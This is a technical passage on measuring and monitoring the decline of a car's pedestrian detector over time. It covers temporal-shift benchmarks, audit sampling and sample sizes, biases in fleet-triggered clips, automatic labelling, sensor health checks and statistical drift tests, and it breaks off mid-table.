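There is more evidence outside driving. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five collections of dated data with six prediction tasks, none of them vehicle perception. In their main test, they trained a model on the years before a split date and compared its scores on held-out data from those years with its scores on later data. As a control, they trained another model on data from all years and tested it on the later period. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the task of predicting deaths in hospital, where 50 corresponds to guessing and 100 to a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

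| Task | Training period | Later period | Loss in points | Later period, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
| Category of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
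| Subject of a research preprint | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |

The mean loss is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which does not match its results. Both figures are too high to be a typical rate of ageing, because Yao and colleagues accepted only data with a substantial loss and chose the split date that made the loss largest for each collection. They left out a rainfall task because training on all months barely improved its score, from 46.1% to 47.6%. This selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to test remedies. None of the 13 training methods they compared was consistently better than ordinary training.

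Training on data from all years is a useful control because it helps show whether outdated training data caused the loss. For news headlines, it restores nearly all the lost performance, so outdated data was the main cause. For hospital readmission, it lowers the score further. Outcomes for the later patients may be harder to predict, in which case newer data would not help. Yao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that difficulty does not explain the losses in any of the tasks.

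*WILDS* (2020), an earlier benchmark of distribution shifts, includes a similar control for satellite images that keeps the amount of training data constant. A model trained on images from 2002 to 2013 scored 59.7% on that period and 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards. A model trained with half its images from after 2013 scored 57.4% on the images from 2016 onwards. A new satellite sensor was introduced in 2014, but the researchers saw a gradual decline with no sharp drop at that point, so the sensor was probably not the main cause.

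The older model's score fell much further on images from Africa than it did on average, from 69.1% within its training period to 32.3% on the later images. The 69.1% was well above the model's overall average, so testing at release would not have identified this slice as weak. For the pedestrian detector, the team should therefore fill in a separate matrix for each important slice, including those in which the detector does well today.

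How fast performance falls also depends on the network's design. Holzinger and Colletti used the same yearbook portraits and found that convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, fell from about 93% on the training period to 79% on later years. The simplest network in the comparison fell from 69% to 62%. The convolutional networks lost twice as many points but still scored much higher on later years. A team choosing between candidates should compare their expected recall at the end of their time in service, since a small drop may only mean that a network was poor from the start.

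### A driving test with almost no loss

*WILDS* also tested driving images and found no substantial loss of accuracy. A network trained on BDD100K, the collection of driving videos behind some of the weather tests described earlier, answered nine yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it contains a pedestrian, a bus or a traffic light. It answered 87.1% correctly on a mix of day and night images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. A network trained on images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.

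This result is consistent with the heavy losses of detectors at night, because the network only had to classify whether any pedestrian was present, without locating or counting them. Suppose an image contains five pedestrians and a network recognises each independently with a probability of 0.5. It will classify the image correctly 97% of the time, because it needs to recognise only one of them, but its recall as a detector would be 0.5. The researchers make a similar point about cars, whose tail lights are easy to notice in the dark even when their outlines are hard to draw. They suggest detection and segmentation as better tests of distribution shift in driving.

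The training set also contained roughly equal numbers of day and night images, so the night test changed only the mix of conditions. Because neither test compared one year with another, the result gives no information about ageing, but it is a good reason to back-test a detector with its own metric.

### Missing evidence from vehicles

A brief search of preprints found no study that tests a vehicle-mounted detector across several years of real driving. One may exist elsewhere, and manufacturers may have unpublished results. Without such a study, any general figure for how much recall a pedestrian detector loses per year is a guess.

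The most closely related papers do not use dated recordings to measure how fast performance falls. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) names seasons and weather as causes of shift and uses shift detection to sort and balance BDD100K to train a better detector. *Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) covers changes of light, weather, season and camera for traffic-sign recognition, but simulates them in CARLA. A simulated winter shows the effect of snow and low sun, but not how streets, vehicles and clothing change over several real years.

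Dashcam video is plentiful. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) selects 36,204 hours of ordinary driving from YouTube, covering 238 countries and territories. People labelled the time of day and the type of vehicle, but an automatic detector labelled pedestrians and other objects. Back-testing a network against these labels would measure its agreement with another detector, and a pedestrian that both missed would not count as a miss. A useful collection would need labels made or checked by people, footage of similar routes in the same months of several years, and a record of the camera and software version.

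### From a back-test to a review interval

A manufacturer with its own dated recordings can use them to decide how long a released detector may run before somebody must measure its performance again. The calculation needs the tolerance from the safety case and the time it takes to respond to a loss:

latest review = time until the loss reaches the tolerance − time needed to respond

In the invented matrix, the detector trained through 2023 lost 0.01 in the first year after its training data ended, and the one trained through 2024 lost 0.02. If the tolerance is 0.02, the worse case reaches it in 12 months. If labelling, retraining and approval take four months, the review must happen within eight months of the end of the training data. The detector is usually released some months after its training data ends, so it spends less than eight months in service before the review. At the average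 loss of 0.015 a year, a steady decline would reach the tolerance in 16 months. The review deadline would then be 12 months, which is too late for a year like 2025.

The calculation uses the whole fall along a row, including the part due to a harder year, because the car misses those pedestrians whatever the reason. The team uses the comparison down a column afterwards, to decide whether retraining would help. If the matrix for pedestrians at night reaches its tolerance sooner than the overall matrix, the team should use the date from the night matrix.

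Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little unless each cell is based on many labelled pedestrians. The periods should also cover whole years or the same months, so that seasonal effects don't distort the comparison. A new camera or a change in image processing needs a separate review, because a curve of gradual loss cannot predict its effect. After release, each review adds a measured value to the bottom row of the matrix, and the team can shorten the interval between reviews if the detector's performance falls faster than its predecessors' did.

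## Measuring current performance with labelled samples from the fleet

A team can use a back-test to decide when to check a detector. The most direct check is to have people label the pedestrians in recent recordings from the fleet and count how many the detector found. If the team draws the recordings at random, they form an audit sample, and the detector's recall on them estimates its recall across the whole fleet.

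### Drawing and labelling an audit sample

The team first chooses which slices to measure and sets a minimum acceptable recall for each. Overall recall at release was 0.95, so a tolerance of 0.02 gives a minimum of 0.93. Recall at night was 0.86 and needs its own minimum, such as 0.82.

Next, the team draws short clips at random within each slice. It should define slices by something other than the detector's output, such as time of day, wiper use or map location. Picking only clips in which the detector found a pedestrian would leave out every clip in which it missed everyone. The clips should also come from many cars and days, because two clips from one drive share the weather, the street and the camera.

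Annotators then label the pedestrians without seeing the detector's boxes. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people corrected boxes that a detector had drawn on driving images. Without a hint about where the detector was unsure, participants mostly adjusted boxes that were already well placed and left the most uncertain ones largely untouched. The experiment was about the position of boxes, but an annotator who sees boxes around nearly all the pedestrians may also overlook the one person without a box. The influence of a detector's suggestions varies with the images. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) found in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* that annotators tended to confirm a suggested class on everyday photographs, but hardly or not at all on KITTI, a widely used driving dataset.

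Unaided annotators make mistakes too. Penquitt and colleagues had experts search for unlabelled objects and found that the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that the original annotators deliberately left out, and most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. Among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high, the missing ones equalled only 3.6% of the original labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. They then had several people mark each image in turn, each adding what the others had missed. This reduced the share of visible objects without labels to 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

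The labelling guide should state the smallest pedestrian to label, and it must be the same guide used for the reference set. The team can also mix some reference clips, without their old labels, into the new batch. If the annotators find more or fewer people in those clips than before, part of any change in recall comes from the labelling.

Finally, the team matches the labels with the boxes that the detector produced on the road. Boxes logged in the car are better than boxes from rerunning the detector on the uploaded clip, because compression can change what the detector finds. The team compares the recall in each slice with the minimum and with the recall on the reference set. For the overall figure, it should average the slice recalls twice, weighted first by today's shares and then by the shares at release. In the earlier example of a fleet that drives more at night, this gives 0.92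 and 0.95, which shows that the detector still performs as it did at release and only the driving has changed.

### How many pedestrians, and how many clips

Suppose recall has fallen from p₁ = 0.95 to p₂ = 0.92. The number of pedestrians needed to notice this depends on two error rates. With a one-sided error of 5%, the test reports a fall in 5% of cases when there is none. With a power of 90%, it reports a real fall of this size in 90% of cases. The matching points of the normal distribution are z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 1.282. With p̄ = 0.935 as the mean of the two recalls, the number from each period is

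n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = [1.645 × 0.3486 + 1.282 × 0.3480]² / 0.03² ≈ 1,155

This assumes that the detector's success with one pedestrian says nothing about its success with the next. Pedestrians in the same clip share the light and the background, so the detector tends to find or miss them together. The design effect is the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for this:

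design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of pedestrians per clip and ρ is the correlation between the results for two pedestrians in the same clip. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the team needs about 3,350 pedestrians, or 168 clips, from each period.

The value of ρ is an assumption, which the team should replace with an estimate from its own reference set. If ρ is 0.3, the requirement rises to 387 clips. Using crowded clips saves limited work because the team needs fewer clips but has more pedestrians to label. With only 5 pedestrians per clip, the team needs 324 clips, but these contain about 1,620 pedestrians, half as many as before. However crowded the clips are, the team needs at least 1,155 × 0.1, or about 116, of them.

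Small falls are expensive to detect. The table uses the same error rates, with 20 pedestrians per clip and ρ = 0.1.

| Recall falls from 0.95 to | Pedestrians if independent | Pedestrians in clips | Clips per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 8,900 | 25,800 | 1,290 |
| 0.93 | 2,410 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 0.92 | 1,155 | 3,350 | 168 |
| 0.90 | 474 | 1,370 | 69 |
| 0.85 | 153 | 440 | 23 |

Noticing a fall of 0.03 in recall at night, from 0.86 to 0.83, takes about 360 clips, because chance variation is larger when recall is further from 1. If the reference set is so large that the error in the release figure is negligible, 81 new clips are enough to notice the fall from 0.95 to 0.92.

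Showing that recall has dropped below the minimum is harder than showing that it has dropped at all. If 168 clips give a recall of 0.92, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.94 and includes the minimum of 0.93. A team that waits for proof of a breach would leave this detector in service. For a safety requirement, it makes more sense to require proof that recall is above the minimum, with the lower 95% confidence limit above 0.93. With 168 clips, a detector whose recall is still 0.95 would pass about nine times in ten, and one at 0.92 would almost never pass. These rates apply to a single comparison, and a team that repeats the test every month needs stricter limits to avoid extra false alarms.

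### Clips recorded because something went wrong

Manufacturers receive many clips from their fleets, but most are unsuitable for an audit because cars usually select them with triggers, which are software rules that start a recording. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes three types that use only current data. Rule-based triggers apply a logical condition to raw signals, such as a threshold that indicates a crash. Semantic triggers detect a kind of object or scene, and error-based triggers respond when behaviour differs from what the system predicted.

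Tesla reported 221 such triggers in 2021, according to the car news site 42HOW. One fired when the radar detected an object that the camera did not, and another when a bounding box shook too much from frame to frame. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2022) says the robotaxi developer picks scenarios for simulation by looking for brake taps, swerves and interventions by the safety driver. The carmaker Rivian presented its recorder in December 2025. In Coconote's transcript of the event, *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a Rivian manager says that engineers can send new triggers to customers' cars between software updates, and that the recorder never captures the vast majority of "boring" driving.

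This is a sensible way to collect training data, because ordinary driving is repetitive. As a basis for measuring recall, however, it can be badly wrong. Suppose that hard braking starts a recording, and that a missed pedestrian is *k* times as likely to cause hard braking as a detected one. If the true recall is R, then

recall in triggered clips = R / (R + k(1 − R))

With *k* = 10, the triggered clips give a recall of 0.66 when true recall is 0.95, and 0.53 when it is 0.92. The trend can be misleading as well as the level, because *k* changes when someone adjusts the trigger or when drivers start to brake earlier. If *k* drops to 6 while true recall falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the triggered clips still give 0.66, so the measurement doesn't show the degradation.

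Semantic triggers can cause the opposite error. Rivian's recorder can search for jaywalking pedestrians, but only among objects the on-board model has detected. A jaywalker the model misses doesn't trigger a recording, so recall on the collected jaywalkers would be close to 1 no matter how poor the model was.

A developer of emergency braking interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) described a safer approach, in which engineers first record a representative dataset of hundreds of thousands of kilometres and then search all of it for hazardous events such as needless full braking. Because they also keep the uneventful driving, they can calculate how often such events occur.

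If a fleet's cars cannot upload everything, the team can add a trigger that fires at random. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a recording each minute, the team receives about 12 clips a day, or 360 a month. Many of these will show empty roads, so the team may want a higher rate in town than on motorways.

### Correcting a deliberately uneven sample

Uneven rates do no harm if the team knows the probability πᵢ with which it drew each labelled pedestrian *i*. It then gives each one the weight 1/πᵢ:

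recall = (sum of 1/πᵢ over detected pedestrians) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all labelled pedestrians)

In the earlier case, recall falls to 0.56 at night but stays at 0.96 by day, when 90% of pedestrians appear. To get a good estimate of night recall, the team labels 1,000 pedestrians from the night and 1,000 from the day. The unweighted average recall is 0.76, which is too low for the fleet because a night pedestrian was nine times as likely to be sampled as a day pedestrian. Counting each night pedestrian one ninth as much gives a recall of (960 + 560/9) / (1,000 + 1,000/9) = 0.92, the true value for the fleet.

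Weighting also lets a team sample more heavily where it expects errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the data into groups and, within each group, draw more of the inputs that the model's scores suggest it got wrong. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On a breast cancer dataset, 50 labels gave the same precision as about 80 random ones, and on one set of digits the method did worse than score-based sampling without groups.

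These were classifiers, which output a score for every input. A detector that misses a pedestrian outputs no box and therefore no score, so a team measuring recall would have to score whole clips instead, for example by how often a box disappears for a few frames. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also allocate labels to each group in proportion to its size, because without labels nobody knows how much the errors vary within each group. A team that needs a reliable figure for pedestrians at night in rain has to give that group far more labels than its proportional share.

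Weighting works only if every clip had some chance of selection, so it can't correct a set of triggered clips, where uneventful driving had no chance. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a clip drawn with a probability of 1 in 10,000 stands for 10,000 clips, and a few misses in it can dominate the estimate.

### Automatic labelling after the drive

Developers now label much of their data by machine. In the Coconote transcript, Rivian's manager says that large offline models label the vast majority of the company's training data. These models are too slow to run in the car. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) explains that an offline system can do better than the on-board one because it can use larger networks and combine lidar returns from a longer period into a denser picture. It can also use later frames, so if a pedestrian walks behind a tree and reappears, it can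 infer that she was there in between. Motional compares the two systems' outputs to find objects that the car missed.

*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) reports that machines labelled the training images of four datasets in 1.27 hours for $1.18, and estimates that human labelling of the same images would take 6,703 hours and cost about $124,000. At such prices, a team could measure recall on millions of pedestrians, and chance variation would no longer matter much.

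Errors in the automatic labels would still matter. Motional wrote in 2021 that its labels were approaching the accuracy of human ones, and *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) says that recent methods surpass human labels. But labels that are accurate on average can still be poor in difficult scenes. *IndoorCrowd* (2026) compared three automatic methods with human labels on 620 indoor frames. In the scene with the densest crowds and the smallest people, average precision was between 0.43 and 0.78, compared with 0.90 or more in the other scenes. One method found at least 88% of the people in every scene, but in the crowded one it drew 3,596 outlines for 2,128 people. The other two found as few as 47%. A detector in a car is also most likely to miss small and half-hidden people.

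If the labeller misses pedestrians at random, measured recall stays correct, because the detector finds the same share of labelled pedestrians as of all pedestrians. But measured recall is too high if the labeller tends to miss the same pedestrians as the detector. Suppose a change in the streets lowers the detector's recall from 0.95 to 0.92, and also makes the labeller, which used to find everyone, miss 3% of pedestrians, all of whom the detector misses too. Measured recall is then 0.92 / 0.97 = 0.948, so the measurement shows almost none of the fall.

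The two networks are likely to share blind spots if they learned from the same recordings or depend on the same sensors. Later frames can reveal a person who was hidden behind a parked van, but not if mud covers that part of the lens throughout the clip. An extra sensor helps more. Rivian expects the lidar on future R2 models to turn them into a "ground truth fleet" for training. The lidar is less useful for auditing those same cars, because their on-board model also uses it.

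The team can correct automatic labels with a small random sample of human ones. It measures recall with automatic labels on all the recordings, and with both kinds of label on the sample:

recall = automatic (all recordings) + [human (sample) − automatic (sample)]

If recall measured with automatic labels is 0.94 on all recordings and 0.945 on the sample, and recall measured with human labels is 0.925 on the sample, the automatic labels overstate recall on the sample by 0.02. The corrected recall for all recordings is therefore 0.94 − 0.02 = 0.92. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) compares how well it performs with different sampling methods. The more closely the two kinds of label agree from clip to clip, the fewer human labels the team needs. It still needs some,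 because only human labels reveal objects that both the network and the automatic labeller miss.

### Silent test runs of new software

Some manufacturers run new software in customers' cars without letting it steer or brake. Tesla calls this shadow mode. According to NVIDIA, which supplied the computers for Tesla's training, a network makes predictions during a drive while Tesla logs its mistakes. Tesla's engineers built a training set of roughly 1 million ten-second clips from such material. Edmunds' *Rivian's New Autonomous Driving Tech Is Boring* reports that Rivian's "apprentice mode" runs unfinished features in the background and compares them with the human driver. According to the Coconote transcript, Rivian also compares the new version with the previous one over tens of millions of miles.

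A silent run can help to decide whether a detector needs replacing. Suppose that a candidate trained on recent data runs beside the deployed detector. Pedestrians whom both find, or both miss, don't affect the difference in recall, so annotators only need to check the disagreements:

difference in recall = (found only by candidate − found only by deployed) / all pedestrians

Suppose that, of 10,000 pedestrians, the candidate alone finds 350 and the deployed detector alone finds 50. The candidate's recall is then 0.03 higher. The deployed detector and the candidate could have recalls of 0.92 and 0.95, or of 0.82 and 0.85, so the team still needs an audit sample to measure the actual values. Comparison with the human driver is less sensitive to missed detections, because missing a pedestrian who stays on the pavement may not change the planned path.

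### Cost, delay, privacy and rare slices

A single audit takes a moderate amount of labelling work, but a team with ten slices needs ten audits. If annotators label 5 frames in each of 168 clips, they label 840 images. Participants in an experiment by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues took about 27 seconds per image to correct existing boxes, and at that rate the audit would take a little over six hours. Drawing boxes on unlabelled images takes longer, and more careful methods multiply the work. Penquitt and colleagues used two people for each box and at least eleven for each class label, which for 3,350 pedestrians would mean more than 43,000 small tasks.

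Labelling causes part of the delay. Motional says it took weeks before automation cut it to hours. Collecting enough clips of a rare slice takes longer. If the fleet supplies 40 suitable clips a month, collecting 168 takes more than four months. A team that tests after one month, with 40 clips from each period, can reliably detect a fall from 0.95 only if it reaches about 0.88 or lower.

Privacy rules exclude some driving from the sample. Rivian's *What choices do I have regarding my vehicle cameras?* says that owners can refuse to share exterior images, and that Rivian takes no images for product improvement from cars built before model year 2025. An audit of the remaining cars would miss the oldest cameras, whose optics have had the most time to age. EV Sportline's *Rivian Expands Autonomy Data Sharing Controls* reports that the cars blocked recording in the first and last three minutes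 of every drive, and that an update then excluded places the owner had saved, such as home or work. These places are often on residential streets, where a child may run out between parked cars. Weighting the samples cannot make up for places that are missing from them, so the team has to cover those places with its own test vehicles.

Deletion rules also affect the reference set. Rivian says in a privacy notice that it deletes most video within one year and keeps a small part longer only as necessary to improve object detection. A manufacturer with similar rules has to decide at release which clips it will need for later comparisons and make sure it is allowed to keep them.

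Some slices stay too small to measure precisely, whatever the labelling budget. Road workers at night in rain may appear in only a few dozen clips a year across the fleet. Labelling all of them will reveal a collapse in recall but not a fall of 0.03. To detect smaller losses, the team has to stage the scene on a test track, or use estimates that need no new labels and accept their weaker guarantees.

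## Testing whether the incoming sensor data have changed

A team can compare incoming sensor data with the reference set every day because, unlike an audit, the comparison needs no labels. It shows whether the data have changed, but not whether the detector has got worse. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation. A few simple calculations per image can reveal mud on a lens, whereas a statistical test on data from the whole fleet might miss it or show only an unexplained difference.

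### Sensor health

The simplest exposure check counts the pixels that are completely black or completely white. Average brightness is less informative because cameras adjust their exposure automatically. A camera with a dirty lens can still produce images of normal brightness by exposing for longer or amplifying the signal more. The car should therefore also log exposure time and amplification and compare them with the usual values for that time of day.

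A common measure of sharpness starts from the difference between each pixel and its four neighbours:

L = (sum of the four neighbours) − 4 × pixel

The variance of L over the image is high when there are many crisp edges and low when the image is blurred. It is also low on an empty motorway, and image noise at night raises it. A useful test therefore compares the variance with that of images from other cars on the same stretch of road, or from the same car's earlier drives there.

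Software can look for a blocked lens by dividing the image into cells and checking which ones hardly change while the car moves. Suppliers also train networks to recognise dirt, but *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes a shortage of data. The supplier Valeo eased this shortage with WoodScape, the first published dataset of soiled lenses. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated dirt, water blur, scratches and soiling to real driving images, with dirt and blur at three levels of severity. A team can use such images to test whether its check responds before the detector starts to miss pedestrians.

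For a lidar, the car can log the share of pulses that return an echo. A dirty cover lowers this share mainly for distant or dark surfaces, because nearby surfaces still return an echo through it. Weaker echoes from familiar surfaces in dry weather are an earlier sign of a dirty cover.

Checking sensor calibration requires comparing sensors. Software projects the lidar points onto the camera image and measures the average distance from edges in the lidar data to the nearest edges in the image, called the calibration residual. For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view, a misalignment of half a degree shifts the points by about 15 pixels near the centre. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the task by training a network to decide whether the two sensors are aligned, without estimating the angles. The paper reports better detection than earlier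 methods, with less computing time.

A residual shows that two sensors disagree, but not which one has moved. The difference matters for detectors that combine lidar and camera data. In *FlowCalib* (2026), the same relative error caused most of the performance loss when the lidar was misaligned with the vehicle, and very little when the camera was. The paper proposes checking the lidar against the vehicle, using the apparent motion of the scene. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight backwards. If the lidar has turned by one degree, they appear to move one degree off that line.

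There is little evidence on how fast cameras age. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) put automotive cameras through initial temperature cycles meant to speed up ageing, and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration. Temperature cycles don't reproduce years of grit and cleaning, so slow clouding remains possible. The paper's monitor is designed to detect distinct faults, such as dirt, ice and permanent defects in the image sensor, and has a reported accuracy of over 97%. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. If 100 of 10,000 checks involve a real fault, and the monitor is wrong on 3% of both the faulty and the fault-free checks, it finds 97 faults and raises 297 false alarms.

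### Comparing logged conditions with the ODD

Cars can easily log the time, position, speed, outside temperature and wiper setting. A map adds the road type, and the time and position give the height of the sun. Software can check each of these against the ODD's limits. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, for example, several minutes at the highest wiper speed suggest that the car was outside it. The recall of 0.95 at release applied only inside the ODD, so the team should analyse such drives separately. It should also find out why the driving system was active during them.

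The mix of conditions can also change within the ODD. For conditions that fall into categories, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if nothing had changed:

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference images were taken at night, and 130 of 1,000 recent ones. If the proportion had not changed, the team would expect 115 night images in each set, so X² = 2 × 15²/115 + 2 × 15²/885 = 4.4. This exceeds 3.84, the critical value at the 5% level for two categories, so the test detects the rise from 10% to 13%. The running example's increase in night driving from 10% to 40% would be obvious after a hundred images.

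This check also shows what has changed, which tests on images often do not. But it covers only the conditions that are logged. Fresh asphalt, a new kind of scooter or stronger noise removal in the camera may leave the log unchanged, so the team also has to compare the images.

### Turning images into features and comparing two sets

An image contains millions of pixel values, too many to compare one by one, so the team passes every image through the same fixed function to produce a short list of numbers called a feature vector. The function can be principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the reference images vary most, or a network trained for another purpose. The team then uses a two-sample test to compare the vectors from the reference set with those from recent driving. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed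 one if both sets came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one feature at a time. F(z) is the share of images in which the feature is at most z, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the two samples. It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the samples' values don't overlap. A team that tests K features separately has K chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction requires at least one feature to have a p-value below 0.05/K before the team declares a shift.

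Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors *a* and *b* are, such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average k within the reference set + average k within the recent set − 2 × average k between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the team shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. The number of image pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size, from about 2 million with 1,000 images in each set to 20 billion with 100,000.

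### Failing Loudly and later work

The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It alters two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), by adding noise, rotating and moving the images, or removing examples of one class. It then measures how often each combination of features and test detects the shift.

The best features were the class probabilities from the very classifier they wanted to monitor, with a separate KS test for each class. This method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. On raw pixels, separate KS tests detected 36%, 54% and 72%. Even the best method struggled when the shift was slight or affected few images:

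| Kind of shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% of images affected | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| All images affected | 64% | 84% | 86% |

These results come from tiny images with one object each. A pedestrian detector outputs a varying number of boxes, so a team would first have to summarise its outputs for each image.

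Later work has looked for better features. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) takes them from large networks trained on very varied images, then uses a second model to estimate how common each feature vector is among clear-weather driving images. The method scores images one at a time, but the results also indicate which changes the features capture. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, one of the best combinations of network and second model accepted 36% of images with light synthetic fog and none with dense synthetic fog. On real images from ACDC, it accepted 2% at night, 8% in fog and 35% in rain.

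Rain was thus much harder to recognise than fog, although the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested on ACDC lost more of their average precision for pedestrians in rain than in fog. The choice of features also matters, since with DINOv2, another widely used network, the monitor accepted at least 83% of the light-fog images.

Similarity to the training data was still somewhat related to performance. Keser and colleagues applied a pixel-labelling network trained on German streets to images from India. Keeping only the quarter of the images most similar to the training data raised the network's score from 43.6 to 49.4, a modest gain for discarding three quarters of the images.

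### A day-and-night test on BDD100K

Xu combined PCA and MMD to compare daytime training images from BDD100K with night images. Each test used 1,000 images from each set, and the p-value averaged 0.03 over 30 repetitions. A sensitive test should give a far smaller p-value for a difference as obvious as day and night, so this combination probably misses many subtler changes.

When Xu added artificial night images to the training data, the average p-value rose to 0.15. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to tell the two sets apart; they may still differ. A detector trained on 40,000 daytime images reached an mAP of 31.8% at night, and 37.9% with artificial images added. Training on equal numbers of real day and night images gave 45.5%. Xu tested five mixes of day and night images but reported the shift for only two comparisons, too few to show how closely the shift measure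 follows performance.

### Reconstruction error as a measure of change

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. It learns from unlabelled images, and it usually restores images like those in its training data better than others. Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, used this to monitor a network that assigns a class to every pixel. They trained both networks on the same images and measured the quality of each restored image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

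PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error), in decibels (dB)

The autoencoder trained on Cityscapes reconstructed its training images with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.6 dB, compared with 20.1 dB for KITTI images. These values correspond to typical pixel errors of roughly 8 and 25 on a scale from 0 to 255.

They then used the earth mover's distance to compare the distribution of PSNR values on new images with that on the training images. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the values in one distribution must move to produce the other. They proposed raising an alarm when the distance exceeds twice its value on validation images from the same dataset. The table lists the distance and the pixel-labelling network's loss, both relative to the training images.

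| Trained on | Tested on | Distance (dB) | Alarm limit (dB) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, validation | 1.31 | 2.62 | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K, validation | 8.29 | 2.62 | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 | 2.62 | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K, validation | 0.51 | 1.02 | 4.8 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes, validation | 0.74 | 1.02 | 9.9 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 3.77 | 1.02 | 9.7 |

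For the network trained on BDD100K, the rule raises an alarm on KITTI but not on Cityscapes, although the loss is practically the same on both. For the network trained on Cityscapes, KITTI has the greatest distance but a much smaller loss than BDD100K. Löhdefink and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 between distance and loss, where 1 means that both put the datasets in the same order. These figures include the training set, for which distance and loss are zero by definition. Without it, the correlations are 0.33 and 0.67, each based on only four datasets.

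The earth mover's distance also added almost nothing in these tests. In every case it equaled the difference between the two average PSNR values to within about 0.01 dB, so a team could track the average instead.

Hell, Hinz and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, compared three such scores with the error of a network that estimates distances from camera images. Reconstruction error did not separate familiar from unfamiliar data in every scenario. One likely reason is that fog removes detail, which makes an image easier to reconstruct. The other two scores, distance between feature vectors and likelihood regret, worked fairly well and correlated strongly with the network's error. Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed likelihood regret in *Likelihood Regret* because models that estimate how probable an image is can rate some unfamiliar images as more probable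 than familiar ones.

Running an autoencoder in the car takes extra computing power. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) reduces this by attaching a second output branch to the existing pixel-labelling network and training that branch to reconstruct the image. The original weights stay frozen, so the labelling accuracy does not change.

### Harmless differences in a large fleet

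With *n* reference images and *m* recent ones, the KS test signals a difference at the 5% level when D exceeds about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 1,000 images on each side, this critical distance is 0.061. With 100,000 it is 0.006. Suppose that one feature measures brightness and separates day from night perfectly. D is then simply the change in the share of night images. If the share of pedestrians at night changes equally, and recall stays at 0.96 by day and 0.86 at night, the typical results are:

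| Night share rises from 10% to | D | Overall recall | Alarm with 1,000 images | Alarm with 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.01 | 0.949 | No | Yes |
| 15% | 0.05 | 0.945 | No | Yes |
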